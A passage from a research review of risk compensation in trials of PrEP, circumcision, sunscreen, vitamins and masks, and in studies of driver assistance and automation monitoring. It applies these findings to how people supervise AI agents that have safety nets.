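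## Randomized trials of protective products

Medical researchers have studied risk compensation in randomized trials of protective products, such as sunscreen and drugs that prevent HIV. Participants in these trials could burn or become infected, so they had more reason to be careful than people playing a computer game. Random assignment also avoids the self-selection problem in studies of helmet wearers in traffic.

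### What blinding hides

In a blinded trial, participants do not know whether they have the product or an inactive placebo. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of infection from each exposure by a share e, and people who know they have it expose themselves m times as often. Their infections, as a share of those among people without the drug, are

- in a blinded trial: 1 − e
- when people know: m(1 − e)

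If e is 0.6 and m is 1.5, infections fall by 60% in a blinded trial but by only 40% among people who know they have the drug, so the offset is one third. To cancel the whole benefit, exposure would have to rise to 1/(1 − e) times its old level, which is 2.5 times here.

Researchers use placebos partly to keep risk compensation out of the result. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) points out that the usual comparisons in such a trial therefore cannot measure it. Participants might take a few more risks because they could be on the drug, but the placebo group would do the same.

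An open-label trial, in which everyone knows what they are taking, preserves any change in behaviour that comes from knowing one is protected. Researchers can give the drug to one group immediately and to another after a delay, and compare the groups during the delay. Knowing what they are taking can also affect how often people visit the clinic and how they answer questions about their behaviour, so these trials need outcomes that do not depend only on self-reports.

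### Drugs that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine people take before possible exposure to HIV to avoid infection. Before it was widely available, there was reason to expect a large drop in condom use. In a French survey cited in *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis*, up to 27% of respondents said they might stop using condoms if they could get PrEP, and 42% said they might use them less.

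In the blinded iPrEx trial, 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries received either PrEP or a placebo. The drug reduced HIV infections by 44%. In *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013) looked for risk compensation by comparing participants according to what they believed they were taking. After 12 weeks, 553 thought they had the drug, 223 thought they had the placebo and 1,429 did not know.

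Among people who had not reported receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial, those who believed they had the drug were no more likely to report it later (risk ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). Syphilis rates did not differ by belief either.

However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned. In the three months before the trial, people who thought they had the drug had averaged 12.8 receptive partners, and those who thought they had the placebo had averaged 7.7. Marcus and colleagues suggest that some people with riskier sex lives came to believe they had the drug because it eased their worries. Without the earlier figures, researchers could have mistaken this difference for risk compensation.

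The analysis was also a weak test, because nobody yet knew how well the drug worked and only about a quarter of participants rated it as highly effective. Among those who thought they had received the drug and that it worked well, the risk ratio was 0.8, but the interval ran from 0.3 to 2.1, so the result does not rule out a doubling of risk-taking.

The open-label PROUD trial came closer to ordinary use. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, randomly assigned 544 men at 13 English clinics to start PrEP immediately or a year later. All had recently had anal sex without a condom and expected to do so again.

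| | Immediate PrEP | Deferred PrEP |
|---|---|---|
| HIV infections per 100 person-years | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners in 90 days | 21% | 12% |
| Any bacterial sexually transmitted infection | 57% | 50% |
| Average number of screens for such infections | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The second row suggests that some men took more risk (p = 0.03), although the total number of partners did not differ significantly. About a quarter of the men did not return the one-year questionnaire. The infection records were more complete, but men on PrEP visited the clinic more often to collect their pills, which gave doctors more chances to find an infection. After adjustment for the number of screens, the odds ratio for any bacterial infection was 1.07, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.46, so a moderate increase is still possible. The adjustment could also hide part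 of an increase if some men came for extra screens because they had taken more risks.

The drug reduced HIV infections by 86%, a net figure that includes the effect of any change in the men's behaviour. Capturing this net effect is the main advantage of the open-label design. McCormack and colleagues also found no sign that anyone became infected while actually taking the pills.

PROUD could not show how more cautious people would respond. Dunn and Glidden note that men who always used condoms were not eligible for PrEP trials, although they have the most room to reduce their condom use. An agent experiment would have the same problem if it recruited only people who already approve everything.

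### Circumcision

Circumcision lowers men's risk of catching HIV from women. A man knows whether he is circumcised, so the three trials that established this, in South Africa, Uganda and Kenya, could not be blinded to the participants. Their results on behaviour, which Mattson, Campbell and colleagues (2008) summarize in *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya*, were mixed:

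- In South Africa, circumcised men averaged 5.9 sexual contacts between months 4 and 12, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and 7.5 compared with 6.4 between months 13 and 21. Adjusting for behaviour barely changed the estimated protection, which went from 60% to 61%.
- In Uganda, there was no consistent difference.
- In Kenya, risky behaviour fell in both groups, but after two years more circumcised men reported sex without a condom. *Now that you are circumcised, you cannot have first sex* gives the figures as 51% and 46%.

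Mattson and colleagues suspected that short questionnaires could miss a change in behaviour, so they took detailed sexual histories from 1,309 men in the Kenyan trial and combined 18 behaviours into a risk score. Neither the scores nor new sexually transmitted infections differed significantly between the groups over a year. In both groups, the share who had unprotected sex with more than one partner fell from 28% to 14% or less.

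The men had received counselling on reducing their risk, and the researchers had told them that the evidence for circumcision was inconclusive. Even so, by the end of the year about three quarters of each group believed that it reduced the risk of HIV. This belief makes the null result more informative than the one from iPrEx, where few people were confident in the drug.

Behaviour might still change once the benefit is well established. *A comparison of sexual risk behaviours and HIV seroprevalence* used national surveys from Uganda in 2004 and 2011, and found that condom use with the most recent non-marital partner fell among circumcised men but not among uncircumcised men. Other risky behaviours did not change significantly, and the surveys cannot rule out other causes for the fall in condom use.

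### Sunscreen and learning from experience

People in a blinded trial may still respond to protection, because they can discover it by using the product. In the summer of 1997, Philippe Autier and colleagues randomly gave 87 French and Swiss volunteers aged 18 to 24 a sunscreen with a sun protection factor of 10 or 30. The factor indicates how much a sunscreen delays sunburn. Autier (2011) explains in *Sunbed use, sunscreen use, childhood sun exposure, and cutaneous melanoma* that the bottles did not show the factor and that the volunteers did not know the trial's real purpose. The group with factor 30 averaged 72.6 hours in the sun during their holidays, compared with 58.2 hours for the group with factor 10.

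Autier, Doré and colleagues (2000), in *Sunscreen use and intentional exposure to ultraviolet A and B radiation*, repeated the trial with 58 people. Median sunbathing time was 3.0 hours a day with factor 30 sunscreen and 2.4 hours with factor 10 (p = 0.054). Both groups started at the same hour on the first two days, but after that the factor 30 group tended to start earlier in the day and the factor 10 group later. Autier and colleagues think people stayed out longer because they had not burned.

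Hedlund's rule that people do not compensate for protection they don't know about therefore needs a qualification, because people can learn about protection from experience without being told. Someone using an agent could similarly become bolder after several harmless mistakes, without reading about the safety net.

The stronger sunscreen did not reduce sunburn in the second trial. With factor 30, 18 of 29 people burned at least once, compared with 17 of 29 with factor 10. People using factor 30 stayed out 25% longer, but that alone cannot explain the result. Factor 30 should let through a third as much burning radiation as factor 10, so even with the extra time their skin should have received only 42% as much. They may have missed patches or applied too thin a layer to get the stated protection.

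A larger trial did not find longer exposure. Dupuy and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled trial testing the impact of high-protection sunscreens on sun-exposure behavior* (2005), gave free sunscreen to 367 people on one-week holidays at French seaside resorts. One group received factor 40 labelled "high protection", another factor 40 labelled "basic protection", and a third factor 12 labelled "basic protection". The first two groups differed only in the label and the last two only in the sunscreen, so the effects of each could be measured separately.

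The label made no difference. People with factor 40 sunbathed for an average of 12.9 hours, compared with 14.6 hours for those with factor 12 (p = 0.06), and fewer of them burned (14% versus 24%). They also used less sunscreen, a median of 30 g compared with 109 g. This could be a different kind of offset, because a thinner layer protects less, but they may also have disliked the cream.

For ethical reasons, the researchers left out a fourth group that would have used a factor 12 product labelled "high protection". That group would have shown what happens when people overestimate their protection. An experiment with automated agents can test this more safely by using simulated files.

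Autier disputes the null result, writing that a reanalysis of the published data found longer intentional exposure with higher factors, although the overall averages show shorter exposure. Autier argues more broadly that sunscreen prolongs exposure when people want a tan, but not when they are in the sun for other reasons. This is consistent with a trial in Nambour, Australia, whose participants wanted to protect their skin. Those who applied sunscreen daily spent about as much time in the sun as those who used it as they wished. But the French holidaymakers were sunbathing too, so motive alone does not explain why they differed from Autier's volunteers.

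### Vitamins and moral licensing

A placebo can also make people believe they are protected when they are not. Live Science's *For Smokers, Vitamins Don't Cancel Out Harmful Habit* describes two experiments in Taiwan with 154 daily smokers. In one, Wen-Bin Chiou and colleagues gave 74 smokers an inactive pill, telling half that it was a sugar pill and half that it was vitamin C. All of them then spent an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, and those who thought they had taken a vitamin smoked more. In an earlier study by the same team, reported in Live Science's *Dietary Supplements Instill Illusion of Invincibility*, people who thought they were taking a vitamin were less likely to exercise and more likely to eat poorly.

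In this case, e is zero and m is greater than one in the formula above, so the belief only adds harm. Chiou's explanation is that smokers who take supplements "can fool themselves into thinking they are protected". However, an hour of smoking in a study is weak evidence of how much people smoke in a whole day, because they might smoke less afterwards.

Another explanation is moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel entitled to a later lapse. A smoker might take a vitamin, feel they have done enough for their health that day, and light another cigarette without thinking it any less dangerous.

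Researchers could separate the two explanations by having some smokers do a good deed unrelated to health. If those smokers then smoked more, licensing would be the more likely cause, since the deed offers no protection. Researchers could tell other smokers that their drinking water already contained the vitamin, which suggests protection but gives them nothing to take credit for.

The distinction matters for agents because a built-in undo button requires no effort or virtue from the user. If licensing were the main mechanism, the button would have little effect, but writing permission rules, as people did in Yan's study, might make users feel entitled to approve the next prompts without reading them.

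### Masks and physical distance

In *Risk compensation during COVID-19*, Luckman, Zeitoun and colleagues (2021) tested whether masks made people stand closer together. They showed online participants pictures of everyday scenes and asked how far they would stay from a stranger. Participants chose shorter distances when either they or the stranger wore a mask, especially if they believed that masks worked.

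Seres, Balleyer and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In a field experiment with 300 people in Berlin, people stood further from an experimenter wearing a mask than from one without a mask. In a separate survey, respondents thought that someone in a mask would want more distance.

The online experiments recorded intentions, and participants could compare scenes with and without masks, so they may have guessed the expected answer. The Berlin experiment recorded real behaviour, but it varied only whether the other person wore a mask. It therefore shows how people respond to a mask as a social signal, but not whether wearing one makes people less careful.

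### Control, awareness and gain

Across these trials, people seem more likely to offset the protection when they control their exposure directly, can tell that they are protected, and gain something from the extra exposure.

| Study | Direct control | Aware of protection | Gain from exposure | More risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunscreen, 1997 and 1998 | Yes | Through experience | Yes | Yes |
| Sunscreen, French resorts | Yes | Through labels and experience | Yes | No longer exposure, but less cream |
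| Sunscreen, Nambour | Partly | Yes | Little | No |
| iPrEx | Shared with partners | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| PROUD | Shared with partners | Yes | Yes | On one measure |
| Circumcision | Shared with partners | Yes, but unsure how well it worked | Yes | Small and inconsistent |
| Vitamin placebo | Yes | Believed it, wrongly | Yes | Yes |
| Masks, online | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes, in stated choices |
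| Masks, Berlin | Yes | Saw another person's mask | Little | No, more distance |

The vitamin experiments and Autier's sunscreen trials fit well. So does iPrEx, where most participants did not know whether they had the drug. The French resort trial is the clearest exception, because its participants met all three conditions but did not stay in the sun longer. The online mask experiments are an exception in the other direction, because people chose to stand closer to a stranger even though this brings little benefit.

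The pattern is a hypothesis drawn from a few very different studies whose results were already known. Counselling could also explain why behaviour changed so little in the HIV trials. A proper test would vary one condition at a time, for example by paying only some participants more for taking on extra exposure.

People meet all three conditions when they choose which tasks to give an agent, see an undo button, and save time with every task they delegate. The pattern therefore predicts that they will delegate riskier work. It predicts a smaller change in which tasks are delegated when an employer decides what the agent does, although employees could still check its work less.

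## Driver assistance in simulators and on test tracks

Drivers who use automated assistance also control their own exposure to risk, know when the system is on, and gain from relying on it, because they can go faster or pay attention to something else. But driver assistance does part of the task, unlike a helmet or sunscreen, so it is one of the older research topics closest to an automated agent.

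Road-safety researchers use the term behavioural adaptation for changes in behaviour that follow a change to cars or roads and that its designers did not intend. The definition comes from a 1990 OECD report, quoted in *Behavioural effects of Advanced Cruise Control Use* (Dragutinovic, Brookhuis and colleagues, 2005), and includes changes that make driving safer. It is broader than risk compensation because it also covers drivers who change their behaviour without choosing to take more risk, such as one who stops watching the road out of boredom.

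Most of the early experiments tested adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car at a chosen speed. It slows the car behind a slower vehicle to maintain a set headway, the gap in seconds between the two. The driver still steers and has to brake when the system does not brake enough.

### How the experiments work

A typical simulator experiment has four steps:

1. Participants practise driving and learn what the system does.
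2. They drive the same route with and without the system, in varied order, while the simulator records speed, headway and position in the lane.
3. On some stretches they also do a second task, such as finding items on a screen. Doing it better with the system on suggests that driving now takes less attention. Cameras can record how long their eyes are off the road.
4. The system then fails, or meets a situation it cannot handle. Researchers measure how quickly and how hard the driver brakes, and whether the car crashes.

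Hoetink (2003), in the Dutch review *Advanced Cruise Control en verkeersveiligheid*, notes that comparing the same drivers across conditions can reveal smaller effects than comparing separate groups. Giving drivers a second task can distort the results, however. In one experiment, participants drove more slowly while doing the second task, which left them more attention to spare and may have hidden a difference in mental effort.

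Researchers also use simulators to test whether drivers understand their role. In *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*, Schömig, Kremer and colleagues (2024) first set out what the display and the driver-monitoring system must make clear, such as the driver's duty to keep watching the road, and then choose driving situations that test each requirement. The procedure assesses usability, so a car could pass even if its drivers become less attentive over the following month.

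### Driving faster and closer

In the best-known early experiment, published by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis in 1998, 38 people drove a simulated motorway with and without adaptive cruise control. Dragutinovic and colleagues, citing Hoedemaeker's thesis, report that the system raised average speed by 8 km/h and shortened average headways by 1.1 to 3 seconds, depending on the type of driver. In *Driving with intelligent vehicles*, Hoedemaeker (2000) adds that participants spent more time in the left lane and swayed more within their lane. In an emergency stop, habitually slow drivers braked much harder with the system than without it, while the braking of habitually fast drivers changed less.

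The shorter headways are weaker evidence than they seem. Hoetink points out that without the system, fast drivers in the simulator kept 2.5 seconds behind the next car and slow drivers 3.5 seconds, while the average on Dutch motorways was about 1.2 seconds. With the system on, headways were just under 1.5 seconds, closer to normal driving. The researchers also set some of these headways themselves.

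The drivers did choose their own speed, so the increase of 8 km/h is better evidence of adaptation. Hoetink suggests that they may have dared to drive faster because this system, unlike the others in the review, could always bring the car to a complete stop. Some participants may also have braked late and hard because the researchers had told them to intervene only when it was really necessary.

In an American field trial by Fancher, Ervin and Bogard (1998), which Hoetink also reviews, 108 people borrowed cars with adaptive cruise control for two to five weeks. Headways were slightly longer with the system on. But this system could slow the car only gently, which may have made drivers more careful. The trial therefore doesn't show how people would respond on the road to a system as capable as the one in the simulator.

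In Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004), eighteen experienced drivers followed another vehicle on a test track with adaptive cruise control off, set to a headway of 1.4 seconds, and set to 2.4 seconds. With it off, they kept an average headway of 2 seconds. With it on, they found more items per minute in a secondary task, but they responded more slowly in a hazard-detection task and held their lane position less steadily. These changes were larger among drivers who scored high on sensation seeking.

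Because the system controlled the headway, drivers could not respond by following more closely. They shifted their attention instead. An agent experiment that measures only task choice could miss a similar shift in attention.

### Staged failures

Rudin-Brown and Parker also simulated a failure of the cruise control during one of the drives. Drivers' trust in the system had grown with use, and the failure did not reduce it. Drivers who tend to attribute events to outside forces took longer to intervene than drivers who believe they control events themselves.

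Hoetink describes a more dangerous failure, staged by Stanton, Young and McCaulder in 1997. The cruise control suddenly accelerated towards the car in front, and a third of the 12 participants crashed. They had done better on a second task with the system on, so some may have been using their spare attention for that task instead of watching the road. However, the simulator did not move, so they could not feel the acceleration as they would have in a real car.

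In a simulator experiment by Nilsson, the driver assistance system worked as designed but could not detect a stationary queue of traffic. A quarter of the drivers using it hit the queue, compared with 10% of those without it. The experiment had only 20 participants, so this difference amounts to very few people. When a car in front braked hard, 90% of the drivers using the system intervened only after its alarm sounded. Participants nevertheless said they trusted the system.

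Drivers can respond late even when they know a system's limits. In a second experiment, Hoedemaeker told all participants that the sensor could not see traffic coming from the right. They still reacted later to such traffic when the cruise control was on. Some also forgot to override the system while overtaking, and it braked while they were in the oncoming lane.

An attentive driver can still respond poorly. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that steering normally links where people look to how they move their hands, and that automatic steering breaks this link. It describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead but drove less steadily after taking over. Similarly, someone supervising an agent may notice an error but not know enough about the agent's work to correct it. Researchers should therefore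 score error detection and correction separately.

### A month with partial automation

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. According to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, about 28% of newly registered vehicles worldwide had such a system in 2024.

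New users can be unusually careful. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* describes a study on two motorways near Salt Lake City, in which people with no experience of partial automation drove five vehicle models. In the first session, they paid more attention to the driving environment with the automation on than when driving manually. Researchers who stopped there could have concluded that partial automation makes drivers more attentive.

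*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks. Each borrowed a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, and decided when to use it. Analysts watched video of motorway driving and recorded how often drivers were handling a phone, eating, grooming or doing something similar. The car's software changed twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version.

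| Group | Time distracted without assistance, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Group's total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 drivers | 12.1%, 16.8% | 5.7%, 18.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B, 10 drivers | 12.8%, 9.6% | 7.4%, 24.7% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| C, 9 drivers | 15.2%, 18.7% | 31.8%, 33.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

In groups A and B, drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it during the first two weeks, and more distracted with it during the last two. A one-session experiment might therefore miss the effect or even get its direction wrong.

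Some of these percentages are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so its 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction. In group A, the increase in overall distraction with Pilot Assist was not statistically significant. Group A also provided most of the data for an earlier report of the same effect, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

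Group C was highly distracted from the start. Its drivers averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B, so they may have adapted within that time. But the researchers also recruited group C differently, and its training emphasized the system's benefits more. The study cannot separate these influences from the effect of the new software.

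Calendar time may therefore be a poor measure of experience with an agent. Researchers could instead compare people who have completed the same number of tasks. As with the code reviews discussed earlier, they would have to seed errors both early and late to see whether experience changed how people responded.

Adaptation may be faster in a simulator than on the road. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, students and university staff showed changes over drives of only ten minutes. The researchers caution that such changes might take longer in a real car, because a simulator is less realistic and engaging.

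### Learning to satisfy the monitor

Many cars monitor drivers and issue reminders when they seem inattentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people who had never used partial automation responded to these reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. The car's Autopilot system treated small forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was attentive. If it detected none, it displayed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds. As a last resort, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

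The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which reminders escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary from IIHS, the American road-safety institute that worked on the study. The first figure alone could suggest that drivers had become less attentive, while the second alone could suggest the opposite.

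Video helped explain the difference. As drivers gained experience, they responded to reminders faster but spent more time looking away from the road or doing other things around each one. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before a warning escalated, and that nudging the wheel would stop it.

The analysts examined behaviour only during the alerts and for ten seconds before and after, so the increase in distraction may not apply to the whole drive. About half of the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so a reminder did not always indicate inattention. One driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. Every car issued reminders, so there was no comparison group to test whether drivers would have been more or less attentive without them.

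People who are used to an agent's confirmation prompts may likewise answer faster while reading less. An experiment should therefore measure both response time and whether users open the relevant file or find a planted error.

### Routine help and emergency protection

Reagan and colleagues distinguish convenience systems, such as cruise control, from systems designed to prevent crashes or make them less severe. Cars with crash-avoidance systems have significantly better crash records than cars without them, so behavioural adaptation has not cancelled the systems' benefit. One possible reason is that an emergency brake does nothing on most trips, so it doesn't free the driver's attention and gives the driver little chance to learn what it can do. Cruise control, by contrast, relieves the driver of work throughout the trip.

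The meta-analysis by Dragutinovic and colleagues offers some support for this idea. Across nine simulator experiments, cruise control had almost no average effect on speed, but speed rose by an average of 2.5 km/h in four experiments and fell by an average of 2.3 km/h in four others. The three largest increases came from systems that took over more of the driving.

Hoedemaeker's result accounts for most of that average increase. The other three increases average only 0.7 km/h. The systems that did more routine work could also offer more protection in an emergency, for example by stopping the car. The comparison therefore cannot show whether drivers sped up because they had less to do or because they felt safer.

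Some evidence from real traffic suggests drivers also adapt to systems that act only occasionally. Sagberg and colleagues (1996) found that taxis with anti-lock brakes, which intervene only when the wheels are about to lock, followed other vehicles more closely than taxis without them. But the drivers of the two kinds of taxi may also have differed in other ways.

*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* examined police and vehicle records for 2.6 million cars in Israel in 2018. The three systems it covered warn drivers about leaving their lane, getting too close to the car in front, or approaching a pedestrian or cyclist. After the researchers adjusted for distance driven, number of cars and type of car, models with these systems had roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets. When they also took parking tickets into account, the association appeared only among models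 with many parking tickets. They interpret this as adaptation by drivers who are prone to breaking rules.

The records count tickets by car model, so they cannot show whether the same people received both kinds of ticket. They also cannot show whether the warnings made drivers speed or whether people who already drove fast chose newer, better-equipped cars. The pattern is consistent with behavioural adaptation on the road, but it does not confirm that the simulator experiments measured the size of that adaptation correctly.

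An agent does routine work, as cruise control does, while a cap on its losses may have no visible effect until something goes wrong. If researchers compare people working by hand with people using a capped agent, any loss of vigilance could come from the agent, the cap or both. To isolate the cap's effect, they need to give both groups the same agent and cap its losses for only one group.

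## Monitoring automation of known reliability

Experiments on cockpit automation usually vary how often the automation fails, not how much is lost when it does. Of the manipulations in the older research, this one comes closest to adding a safety net. In the first section's model, a check is worthwhile when pd(1 − r)L exceeds c. Halving the error probability p lowers the expected loss from not checking, so it affects that decision exactly as a net that recovers half of every loss would.

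A safety net leaves an agent as error-prone as before, so a user who keeps checking will see just as many mistakes. An agent that errs half as often deserves more trust and gives its user fewer mistakes to find. People in a reliability experiment may therefore check less because checking is less worthwhile, or miss more errors because they have had less practice at spotting them.

### The multi-task experiment

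The best-known experiment used the flight simulation described in the first section. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave an early account of it in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. The researchers told the 24 participants to concentrate on steering and managing fuel. They also said that the monitoring routine was not completely reliable, without saying how reliable it was, and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

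Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the routine caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice that the pointer on one of four meters had shifted and press a key. If the participant didn't respond within ten seconds, the fault corrected itself.

| Condition | Reliability in each block | Malfunctions left to the participant |
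|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 2 |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 7 |
| Variable | Alternating between the two | 2 or 7 |

The constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 later ones. After the fourth block, the variable-reliability group caught more than 80% of the routine's failures, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers shut the routine down completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the variable-reliability group.

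Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. People cannot settle into such a view when the automation changes every ten minutes.

The result is less relevant to safety nets than it first appears, because the two groups differed in how consistent the automation's reliability was. Averaged over the blocks, both groups had the same number of failures to catch, so the expected consequences of not monitoring were also the same. The comparison between constant high and constant low reliability does resemble a safety net. The researchers were surprised to find no significant difference in detection there, but with 24 people divided among the different schedules, they could easily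 have missed a moderate effect.

The problem seems to arise only when people have other tasks, since it did not appear in the 1993 article when monitoring was the only task. Thackray and Touchstone had earlier found no clear complacency in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, where participants also had no other task. An experiment in which people only monitor an agent could therefore miss a loss of vigilance that would appear if they also had other work.

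### Rare failures

Even the "high" reliability of 87.5% is poor for software that people use every day. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem at 99% or more, but testing this takes a lot of work. At 99%, the automated routine in their simulation would miss about one malfunction every 62 minutes, so a participant might face only one failure in a session and detect either 0% or 100% of failures. If one group really detects 80% of such failures and another 60%, a study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

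Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies of reliability alongside trust, experience with the system and the complexity of the monitoring. These factors are hard to separate outside the laboratory, because the longer people use a system that rarely fails, the more they trust it. Later research has generally linked higher reliability with poorer monitoring, especially when nobody explains why the automation behaves as it does. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in both experts and novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

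### The dispute over "complacency"

The word "complacency" implies a fault. An American aviation incident reporting system defined it as self-satisfaction that can lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that such language blames the operator when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

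They also pointed out that a low detection rate alone does not prove a lapse. Someone with several tasks should look less often at the one that rarely goes wrong, and will then miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show a lapse, the researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less than that. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring", which makes sense only if there is an optimum to compare with. Many experiments have instead scored complacency from missed or late detections.

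A short calculation shows how the optimum moves. Suppose an agent makes λ errors a day, and each costs the user h dollars a day until the user finds it. A net recovers a share r of that loss. The user inspects the agent's work f times a day at regular intervals, pays c each time, and finds every error made since the last inspection. An error then goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, or 1/(2f) days, so

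daily cost = cf + λ(1 − r)h/(2f)

and the cost is lowest at f = √(λ(1 − r)h/(2c)).

Now let the agent handle 100 messages a day, with h = $4 and c = $2.

| Reliability | Loss recovered | Errors per day | Best number of inspections per day | Daily loss to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0% | 4 | 2 | $4 |
| 99% | 0% | 1 | 1 | $2 |
| 96% | 75% | 4 | 1 | $2 |
| 99% | 75% | 1 | 0.5 | $1 |

The user should inspect half as often if errors fall by three quarters, or if the safety net recovers three quarters of every loss. If a researcher counts an error as detected only when the user finds it within 12 hours, inspecting half as often lowers the detection score from 100% to 50%, although the user has done nothing wrong.

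The net would have reduced the daily loss from $4 to $1 if the user had kept inspecting twice a day. The loss falls only to $2 because the user sensibly inspects less often, which removes a third of the expected benefit. Even a weak net reduces inspections a little in this model, because the user can adjust how often to look. In the first section's model, the user either checked or did not, so a weak net could leave behaviour unchanged.

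It is harder to say whether people in the flight simulation checked the automation too rarely. If the constant-reliability group had sensibly shifted its attention to steering and managing fuel, it might have done better at those tasks, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in either. Spare attention can help with such tasks, since people in another experiment in the same report steered better when the computer took over the monitoring or the fuel. This counts against the idea that the constant-reliability group benefited from shifting its attention.

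On the other hand, the instructions told participants to concentrate on the manual tasks, and a missed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds. The report states no penalty for a miss, so readers can't calculate how much monitoring would have been worthwhile. An experiment with automated agents can avoid this problem by stating how much participants lose for each undetected error and each check.

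*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing optimum by attaching a cost to how people divided their attention in a multi-task flight simulation. In this model, the best strategy was the same at every level of reliability. This need not contradict the calculation above, because the best strategy depends on the goal. Someone who must catch every failure within ten seconds has to look at least every ten seconds, however rare failures are, while someone who wants to keep total costs down should look less often as failures become rarer.

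When the researchers applied the model to existing data, people using constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which fits the original claim. But they became more efficient over time, and the paper argues that this does not fit an explanation based on complacency.

Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance discusses, would drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether they accepted it. One of her examples is working at height, where people may play down the danger because fall protection is in place. For an agent, the first question is how often the user believes it makes mistakes, which an experimenter can ask directly.

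### How people learn an agent's reliability

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American participants used what appeared to be a single AI system for three tasks, in varied order. A script made its answers correct in 30% of cases when judging grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. After each decision, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. They received a £2.25 fee, plus up to £3 for good performance.

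To judge whether people learned at a sensible speed, the researchers measured how firmly each person held their first belief. They asked participants what they would believe after one more correct answer and after one more wrong one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, converts these answers into a measure of certainty. Someone who starts at 80% and expects to move to 82% after a correct answer or 72% after a wrong one is as sure as if they had already seen nine answers. The same formula then gives the right belief after every later round.

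Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula required. The fraction was 0.52 in the strictest analysis, which used fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds because many answers to the hypothetical questions failed its quality checks. Looser rules gave 0.47 to 0.49. People may also have exaggerated how much a single answer would sway them, which would make their later learning look slow by comparison.

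### The first failure

The formula also gives a benchmark for how quickly trust should recover. If a user believes that an agent is right with probability m, one failure lowers that belief, and it takes m/(1 − m) successes to restore it. The user needs four successes at 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. This number does not depend on how firmly the user held the belief, because a user who updates half as much after each outcome loses half as much trust after the failure and regains it half as fast.

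A first failure by a very reliable agent can lower even a rational user's trust for a long time. Someone who thinks an agent is 99% reliable and gives it ten tasks a day would need about ten days without another error to regain that belief. The drop may be tiny, though, if the belief rests on hundreds of earlier successes.

People's actual reactions to automation failures vary. Biswas and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify. In the test-track study described in the previous section, however, a cruise control failure did not reduce drivers' trust. The 2026 experiment cannot resolve this difference because its main analysis estimates a single learning rate for successes and failures together.

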